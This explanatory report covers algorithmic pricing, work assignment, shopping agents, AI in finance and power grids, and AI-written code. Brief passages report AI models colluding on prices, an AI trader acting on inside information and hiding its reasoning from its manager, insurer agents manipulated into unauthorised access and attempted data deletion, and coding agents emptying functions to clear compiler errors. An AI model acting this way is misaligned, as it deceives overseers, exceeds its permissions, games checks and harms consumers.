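Two shops with separate owners find it hard to stay at $1.92, because either can cut its price to $1.66 and earn $7 more that day. But if the other responds by charging $1.47 and the first has to follow, each earns $12 a day less than at $1.92, so the first shop loses more in one day of the price war than it gained from the cut.

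Pricing algorithms can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which software keeps a running estimate of the profit each price leads to, usually picks the best price and sometimes tries another. Their algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. After one cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. The algorithms behaved the same way when the researchers changed the number of sellers or made costs or demand unequal.

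The result depends on the market and the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard algorithms ended up charging little more than cost. The algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. At one price change an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years.

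### Language models reach high prices much faster

Language models don't need that long training, because they can draw on what they learned from text. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two models each set one seller's price for 300 rounds. They could see past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers told them to maximize long-term profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

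Small changes in the instructions affected the sellers' prices and profits. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit, the sellers' combined profit came close to what a single owner would have earned. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason prices were high. The main experiments used GPT-4, but the results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

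How a firm connects a pricing model to the market can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, models that set one price each round after seeing the full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

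Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them instead of setting the same high price. Language models that sold several products did this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is much rarer. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became easy for them to buy in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how quickly a station reacted to its rivals. A station might have adopted the software because its margins were already changing, so to separate cause from effect, they used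 adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station.

Adopting pricing software raised margins, the difference between price and cost, only at fuel stations that had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, by 28% according to a 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues. Weaker competition fits this pattern better than improved demand prediction, which should also have raised margins at stations without rivals. However, the researchers could not inspect the software and may have misjudged when some stations adopted it.

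### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, supplied competing landlords with the same software for recommending rents, so its algorithm did not have to learn how a rival's would react. The Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from those landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited price cuts.

A federal judge approved a settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, though it can still train its models on such data that is at least a year old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to Rico (2025), the deal included no damages and no admission of wrongdoing.

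In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a separate class action, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented homes in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

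The federal terms cover shared private data and features that align prices, so they would probably not have stopped the models in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which received only each other's prices and their own results. US antitrust law mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and two algorithms that separately learn to avoid price wars may never have made such an agreement. Relying on that gap would still be risky for firms. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

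### Software that assigns work

Ride-hailing, delivery and warehouse companies coordinate largely by command. Uber, for example, collects requests for a few seconds and assigns drivers to them as a group, rather than giving each passenger the nearest free driver. Suppose one driver is 2 minutes from Maria and 3 minutes from Tom, while another is 4 minutes from Maria and 12 from Tom. If Maria orders first and gets the nearest driver, the two passengers wait 14 minutes in total. Swapping the drivers cuts this to 7 minutes, although Maria waits 2 minutes longer.

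Drivers can often refuse a trip, but can choose only from the trips the system offers. Delivery apps predict when a meal will be ready, so that the courier doesn't arrive too early. In many warehouses, software tells each worker which shelf to go to next and records how long they take.

Workers may prefer getting their tasks from a machine to taking orders from a person. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned workers in an Alibaba warehouse to get their lists of items from a machine or from a human distributor. The same rule produced the lists in both groups, but workers who got them from the machine thought the process was fairer and picked items about 16–18% more efficiently. The gain came from how workers saw the assignment, so it might shrink if they came to distrust the system.

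The records that help software assign work can also put workers under pressure. In 2019, The Verge published documents showing that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon's tracking system could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, although the company said supervisors could override it. On the scale used here, such a system decides subject to review.

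### Personal agents that buy and negotiate

Software has set prices and assigned work for years, but agents that make deals for ordinary people are new. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

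Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its AI agent, Muse, helps them make a sale, while basic use stays free for consumers. Muse is supposed to work for the buyer, but Meta would earn money from the seller. If two shops offered the same pen and only one paid the fee, Meta would earn more when Muse chose the shop that paid. This gives Meta an incentive to favour sellers that pay, though it is not evidence that Muse does so.

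OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Dots can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for US subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. The wallet replaces the card number with a payment token, so the agent never gets the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects that people will later let Dots make purchases without reviewing each one, within limits they set on spending, category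 or time.

Agents can buy only from businesses that allow them. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant within two weeks of its launch, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse. In November, United Airlines announced restrictions on agents, including those that reach its systems through travel agencies. These businesses also have a commercial reason to be careful, because a customer who shops through Muse may never see their websites.

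### Protocols for identity and payment

Agents also need protocols, or shared technical rules, to deal with businesses and each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the main ones by the problem they solve. Anthropic's MCP connects an agent to outside tools and data. x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a website answer a request with a price, which the agent can pay before trying again. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets others check an agent's identity and past behaviour. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents.

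None of the three existing protocols determines who gets something that many agents request at once. If 500 agents try to book the last hotel room in a city, the room may go to the fastest agent. Economists have designed auctions and other matching systems for such problems, but someone would have to build them into the markets where agents trade.

### What agents did in test markets

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for businesses, negotiated with the businesses' agents and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when their searches turned up the right businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. Businesses in such a market would have good reason to spend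 money on faster replies rather than on improving what they sell.

Other studies have found that results depend heavily on which model a person uses. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers using OpenAI's models got 32–40% of the two sides' combined gains from a deal. Buyers using Google's models got about half, and those using Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, got 70–73%. The most capable models never accepted a loss-making contract, while the weakest did so 16–22% of the time.

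For one week, Anthropic ran a market in which agents running Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings, including a snowboard and a folding bicycle. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* describes four parallel versions, two of which mixed a larger model with a smaller one. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were colleagues trading small items, so the test can't show how agents would behave among strangers with more to gain from cheating.

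*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence, including Anthropic's work, that people with weaker AI agents tend to lose in negotiations. They may not notice. For example, a buyer who pays $65 for a bicycle can't know that a better agent would have got it for $50.

### Who gains from cheaper deals?

Many deals are not worth the time they take to make. Few people would spend an hour on the phone to save $5 a month on broadband, but an agent could ask every provider for a better price every month. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how agents, if widely available, could compare prices, flag deceptive ones and bargain for consumers. Cheap agents could also let a start-up do work that used to need a large staff. But large firms can afford more and better agents, which could strengthen their position.

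It is unclear whether faster comparison would keep prices down. If customers' agents checked the two pen shops every minute, a shop that cut its price would win customers almost at once, so cutting would be more attractive. But the other shop's software could match the cut within a minute, before the extra sales had made up for the lower price. German drivers could already compare petrol prices on their phones in the years when margins rose, so easy comparison is not enough to prevent high prices.

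People without agents could gain or lose, depending on whether sellers can charge them a different price. If a broadband company has to offer everyone the same price, customers with agents may push that price down for everybody. If it can quote each customer privately, it can give discounts to those whose agents bargain and recover the money from the rest. For example, if it needs an average of $50 from 100 customers, and 60 of them have agents that get the price down to $45, the other 40 would have to pay $57.50.

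One proposed remedy is to give everyone a basic agent. We think this would help with tasks such as finding the cheapest broadband, where even a simple agent is much better than none. It would help much less in a negotiation with a company whose agent is far more capable.

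## How do AI systems allocate money and electricity?

AI helps decide who can borrow, which card payments go through and which shares investment funds buy. An agent that compares broadband prices could also compare interest rates and move its user's savings to another bank, but few people have given an agent that much control. On electricity grids, AI mainly forecasts how much power people will need and how much wind and solar farms will supply.

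### AI in banks and investment funds

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), examines how banks and asset managers use AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that financial firms increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Using the same technology can expose firms to shared risks, even when they use it for different tasks. The study also identifies risks from unreliable models, cyberattacks and dependence on outside providers.

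Some of the study's evidence on adoption is already out of date. It cites a rise in automation on Anthropic's Claude website from 27% of task-oriented conversations in January 2025 to 39% that August, but the share fell slightly the following winter.

ECB president Christine Lagarde gave newer figures in a speech, *Where AI risks meet* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the large euro area banks classed as "significant" use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But only 5% of asset managers surveyed this year said they gave AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades.

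A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found a similar gap in UK financial firms, where three quarters used AI but only 2% of the uses they described involved fully autonomous decisions. UK firms have since gone further, and Eurofi's *How Artificial Intelligence is being used in UK financial services* (2026) describes many as working out how to build AI into live, core processes. The 2% figure also counts every use equally, regardless of how much money it handles.

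What people still decide depends on the task:

| Task | What the model decides | What people decide | Degree of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a loan application | How likely the applicant is to default | The threshold, the interest rate and unclear cases | Assists, or decides subject to review if software applies the threshold |
| Blocking fraud | Whether a payment goes through | How suspicious a payment must look, and what to do about complaints | Decides subject to review, but only afterwards |
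| Managing a portfolio | Which investments look promising | What to buy, in most funds | Mostly assists |
| Trading | When to send each order, and at what size and price | The strategy, the limits and when to switch the program off | Decides alone within the limits |

### Lending and payments

A lender's interest rate affects who gets a loan as much as its model does. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan if the borrower repays it and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when one borrower in seven defaults, because the other six bring in $600, so it would refuse anyone whose chance of default was above about 14%. If it raised its interest rate and earned $150 on each good loan, it could accept a risk of up to 20%. More people would qualify, at the higher rate, with no change in the model's predictions.

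Many lenders let software apply a score threshold to small loans, which makes it hard to say who made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. A scoring company in the EU therefore can't always claim that its customers make the decisions, as Workday claims about hiring.

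More accurate credit scores don't help every group equally. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied machine learning to US mortgage data and estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to benefit from the technology.

Fraud models have to assess a payment while the customer waits at the till. Mastercard said in 2024 that its newest model took less than 50 milliseconds to do this. Nobody can review the decision in that time, so people get involved only afterwards, for example when the customer confirms by text that the payment was genuine.

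Even a good fraud model blocks many honest payments, because fraud is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments will stop 90 fraudulent payments and about 500 honest ones. The bank can block fewer honest payments by raising the threshold for blocking, but it will miss more fraud. For most customers a blocked payment is a minor nuisance, though it can be serious for someone trying to pay for petrol at night with their only card.

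### Investing and trading

In portfolio management, AI mostly does research. A fund manager might choose which shares to buy after reading a language model's summaries of 200 company reports. The summaries may influence that choice, just as an AI summary of the evidence may influence a judge.

Software has much more freedom once the manager has decided to trade. A fund that wants to sell $50 million of shares rarely offers them all at once, because such a large order would push the price down. A program splits the sale into many small orders and chooses the timing, size and price of each. Other programs also choose what to trade, within limits people set on losses and holdings.

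The ECB research article *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets to trading based on machine learning. We think that is probably too high, because similar figures have circulated for years for algorithmic trading of every kind, much of which uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

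Regulators are preparing for that to change. Adrian (2026) warns that trading agents could change strategies quickly and affect one another in ways regulators would struggle to follow in real time. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model, playing a trader, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. A supervisor who relied on the model's explanations would have missed the insider trading.

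In October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the world's main financial regulators, published 12 recommended practices for using AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the FSB's case studies, in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB's practices include human oversight in proportion to the risk, but they are voluntary.

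### How ten funds can sell at once

Herding happens when many investors make the same trade at about the same time. They may be copying one another, or they may have interpreted the same signal in the same way, which can happen even if they don't know the others exist.

Suppose ten funds own shares in the same company, and a harmless but ambiguous news report appears. Each fund's model has a 10% chance of misreading the report as bad news and selling. Each fund that sells pushes the price down by 1%.

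| Models the funds use | Average number of funds that sell | Chance that five or more sell | Chance that all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 1 | About 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One model shared by five funds, and five separate models | 1 | About 10% | 1 in a million |
| One model shared by all ten | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The chance of a 5% fall in price rises about sixtyfold when only half of the funds share a model. A regulator who examined each fund alone would miss this increase, because each fund's error rate stays the same. If some investors have a rule to sell after a 5% fall, their sales will push the price down further.

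The example leaves out other investors, who may notice that the shares have become cheap and buy them. It also has a shared model always giving every fund the same answer, although funds may use different data and instructions. If the news really were bad, selling together would be useful because the price would reach its new value sooner.

Investors herded by following similar rules even before AI. In the 1980s, many large US investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more as prices fell. These sales added to the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. Barr worries that traders may now depend on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, so that one flaw or manipulated input could affect many of them.

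### Do language models follow the crowd?

Experiments suggest that language models copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) at the Federal Reserve repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. Participants in these studies trade one after another. Each gets a private clue about an asset's value and can see how earlier participants traded.

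Copying earlier buyers is often a mistake in this kind of market. If four people have bought, the price has already risen to reflect what they seemed to know, so the fifth person's only advantage is their own private information. The models mostly relied on their private information and made more rational decisions than human participants had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading advice could reduce the number of price bubbles that form when investors follow one another.

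This result counts against the usual worry, but it depended on the set-up. When the researchers explicitly guided the models to maximize profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was the best choice. In other versions, the models showed some human biases. Liu notes in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the study, that the effect could have gone either way, because software may be less biased than people or may reflect their biases.

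The models in this experiment also had separate clues, whereas ten funds could give the same model the same news. Even if a model ignores what other traders do, it can misread a report in the same way for everyone who uses it. We therefore think the study provides good evidence about copying but little about shared errors.

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found a kind of error that many users could share. Language models chose between a safe asset and a risky one after seeing an unrelated image. Positive images made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset. The images hardly changed the models' stated estimates of the probability of success, so checking those estimates would not have revealed the problem.

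The ECB article compares two kinds of AI in a simulated fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw its money. Withdrawing brings a small but certain return, while staying pays more if the fund survives and may pay nothing if it fails. A strong enough fund can survive even if everyone withdraws, so nobody has a good reason to do so.

Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, all withdrew even when the fund was strong. Each time a fund failed during training, the software lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Once it started withdrawing, it had few chances to learn that staying was usually profitable. The sellers in the pricing experiments learned to cooperate for higher profits, but these investors all ended up worse off.

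Investors that used language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was in a middling condition, each investor's best choice was to do what the others did. Their choices were hard to predict in that case because identical models with identical instructions produced different predictions of what the others would do. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's condition brought their decisions closer together, but made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

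So ten funds that buy the same language model might not all sell at once, although they do in the last row of the table. Funds whose trading programs learn by trial and error might all sell at once, even if each fund built its own program. Counting how many funds share a provider would not distinguish between these cases.

### Agents that move savings

Barr warned that AI agents could also move deposits automatically when they detect signs of strain at a bank or a better interest rate elsewhere. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't get the money back immediately, so it can fail if too many customers withdraw at the same time.

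Bank runs can already happen very quickly. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. Many of those customers had to hear the news and decide to act, often after talking to one another. AI agents that monitored banks continuously could skip those steps and withdraw money at any hour.

Agents could also make runs less likely if they were better than frightened people at telling a weak bank from a sound one. The language models in the ECB simulation recognized a strong fund, but a bank in doubtful condition is more like the middling fund, where each investor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission, so a bank might not know whether the customer wanted a withdrawal.

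### How a grid operator matches supply and demand

Grids store little electricity compared with what people use, so power stations, wind farms and batteries have to supply almost exactly what people are using at each moment. The grid operator is responsible for this. It starts a day or more ahead by forecasting demand from the weather, the time of day and the calendar, and by estimating how much wind and solar power to expect.

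The operator then schedules power stations, either directly or through a market it runs. Suppose the operator expects demand of 900 megawatts (MW) tomorrow evening and 300 MW of wind power. Gas plant A can supply 400 MW at $40 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can supply another 400 MW at $70. The cheapest plan is to run A at full power and B at 200 MW, which leaves 200 MW of B's capacity in reserve.

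If the wind supplies only 150 MW, B can cover the gap. If it supplies only 50 MW, B would have to produce 450 MW, 50 MW more than it can. An incorrect forecast can cause a shortage even when the operator follows the plan, so operators keep additional reserves. Real schedules involve hundreds of plants and the limits of each power line. Optimization software calculates these schedules from equations engineers wrote, so this step does not depend on machine learning.

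Electricity supply and demand still differ from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value of 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. Automatic controllers at power stations and batteries detect this and raise output within seconds. Software at the control centre then sends plants new targets every few seconds, and over the following minutes human operators call on slower reserves. The automatic parts mostly follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance.

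### Where grids use machine learning

Machine learning has been in everyday use for forecasting since the 1990s. A 1998 paper by Khotanzad and colleagues reported that 35 utilities in the United States and Canada used their neural network, a type of model that learns from examples, to predict demand. Machine learning now has more varied uses, which are at different stages.

| Use | Stage | Who describes it |
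|---|---|---|
| Predicting demand | In operation | The forecaster's developers |
| Predicting solar output in Britain from satellite images | In operation, as information for the control room | The developer, the nonprofit Open Climate Fix |
| Choosing when a large Australian battery buys and sells | In operation at the battery, not in the grid's control room | The vendor, Tesla |
| Finding damaged equipment in drone photographs | Advises inspectors | The Californian utility PG&E |
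| Reading reports of equipment outages | Trial announced in 2025 | California's grid operator |
| Rerouting power around overloaded lines | Tested in simulations | The French grid operator, RTE |

The schedule depends on the forecast, so the forecast can have more influence than "advises" suggests, even though it doesn't switch anything on. Operators can partly check it the next day against how much power people used. They also have an incentive to keep a cautious reserve, because the public will blame them for a blackout.

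Vendors' figures often describe the benefit to the owner of a wind farm or battery, so they need more careful reading. In 2019, Google said that machine learning had raised the value of energy from its 700 MW of US wind power by roughly 20%. Its model predicted output 36 hours ahead, which allowed Google to promise deliveries in advance. Google compared this with making no advance promises, so the figure does not show that the model was better than another good forecast or that the grid became more reliable.

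Tesla says its Autobidder software trades automatically for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. The software affects when the battery offers power and at what price. But the market operator's software chooses among all suppliers' offers every five minutes, within the grid's safety limits.

Researchers hope to have AI systems control more of the grid. RTE has organized competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents control a simulated grid, for example by changing how power lines connect at a substation. An agent can cause thousands of blackouts in the simulation while it learns, but even one blackout on a real grid could cut off a hospital.

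### Trading can stop, but a grid cannot

Financial regulators can let software act alone partly because they can stop the market. US exchanges introduced trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the 1987 crash, and regulators extended them to individual shares after the "flash crash" of 2010. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. EU rules also require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

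*AI and systemic risk* (2025), by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, proposes strengthening circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move sharply. A pause gives people time to find out whether bad news is true, but it can't change the decisions of ten funds that use the same faulty model. Pauses would not help with bank runs, because a bank that refuses withdrawals for 15 minutes is likely to frighten more customers.

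Operators can't pause a power grid while they investigate a fault. On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected soon afterwards. The grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 cycles a second in just over a minute. Automatic devices then cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. AI didn't cause this, but a program that wrongly disconnected the same amount of supply would have left operators no more time to react. Nor can operators undo the effects of a power cut, such as a train stopped in a tunnel, the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade the same afternoon.

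This helps explain why grid operators have mostly limited machine learning to forecasts and advice, even though grids have relied on automatic controls for far longer than stock markets have. Operators are used to machines that act without human approval, but they want to know in advance what those machines will do.

Herding can also disrupt power grids. If a million electric cars, each drawing 7 kilowatts, start charging when a cheap night rate begins, demand jumps by 7,000 MW at once. Smarter charging software could make this worse if it picked the same cheapest minute for every car. Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to price signals, which would spread the same increase over ten minutes, at about 12 MW a second. Drivers can override the delay if they need to charge immediately.

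## Who writes, repairs and defends the software everything else runs on?

The random delay in a British car charger is a few lines of software, and a programmer who deleted them would bring back the sudden jump in electricity demand that the delay prevents. Changing one number in a program can also move insults to the top of a feed, or disqualify loan applicants who would have qualified the day before. Whoever changes the software can therefore change how the other five functions work, sometimes before the people in charge of them notice. That makes writing and maintaining software a function of its own. Programmers now leave much of this work to AI agents, which write new code, repair old code and look for security flaws.

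### What "90% of the code" counts

Anthropic says in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. It also does not give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes.

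Past claims about how much code AI writes turned out to mean different things. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of only a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was nearer 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in May 2026 AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into the shared collection it builds its products from.

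The share of code that AI wrote doesn't show who made the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

The amount of code is also a poor guide to progress. According to the prospectus, average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic had earlier reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter as in 2024, and warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The two figures probably measure different things, since use of Claude is unlikely to have grown that much in three months. In August, between the two reports, the company said AI had made its research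 significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### More changes, but fewer extra releases

Anthropic makes the tool it is measuring, so ordinary firms are a better test. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the main program, usually after a colleague reviews them.

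It took ten months to reach the target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. This estimate is cautious because it excludes any improvement that everyone experienced at the same time. The gain was about 44% in newer parts of the codebase, but only 12% in parts created before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

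The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer increased by about 1.4 times because there were so many more changes. A low reversal rate is only weak evidence of quality, because developers don't reverse mistakes that nobody has found. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to change each year.

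*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code by matching records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use of apps did not rise.

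Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the steps that still depend on people. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, four for writing the code and six for deciding what to build and for reviewing and testing the code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the feature takes about 7.4 days, so the team can release 35% more features a year. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could release only 67% more. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If it were zero, extra AI would add nothing to output without extra human work.

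### How one engineer rewrote Bun in 11 days

AI can speed up a job far more when software can check the result. People download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript programs, more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the company has an interest in the story.

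The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig and kept developing memory errors. Zig programmers must specify when the program should release each piece of memory. Forgetting to release it wastes memory, and releasing it too early can crash the program. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Agents then read every file to work out how long the program needed each piece of data. After a trial on three files, Sumner set agents to work on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were disrupting one another's unfinished work, because they shared one copy of the code. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the work between four copies, with 16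 agents on each. The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, and other Claude agents reviewed every line.

None of this code worked at first. One reorganization exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents cleared theirs by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which also removed whatever the functions were supposed to do. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

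The agents then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Once all the tests passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, Sumner checked that none had been skipped, tried some commands by hand and merged the new version. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

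Users and developers later found 19 new faults, all since fixed. One arose because an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so a feature worked in testing but broke for some users. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in an installed copy.

The tests made this possible. They contained more than a million checks, and the developers had written them in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions. A team building a new benefits system has no older version that gives the right answers, so it has to decide what they are. If the team gets them wrong, an agent can pass a test that checks the wrong thing.

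### Finding flaws before attackers do

Bun's developers also use AI to defend it. A program called a fuzzer feeds Bun strange inputs day and night and records any that make it fail. It passes these to Claude, which writes a proposed repair and a test that reproduces the fault, and a person reviews both. Sumner reports that about 100 billion runs have led to around 15 repairs. Since the rewrite, the developers have also completed 11 rounds of reviews by Claude Code Security, an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in the code.

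AI systems can find and repair software flaws without help from people. In August 2025, seven teams' systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The organizers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted.

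Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and an input that triggers it. A defender then writes a repair, while an attacker looks for a way to break in through the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. Breaking into an undefended simulated network doesn't show that a model could break into a real one whose owners were watching for attacks. The European Central Bank treats AI's role in cybersecurity as a matter of financial stability in its special feature *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026).

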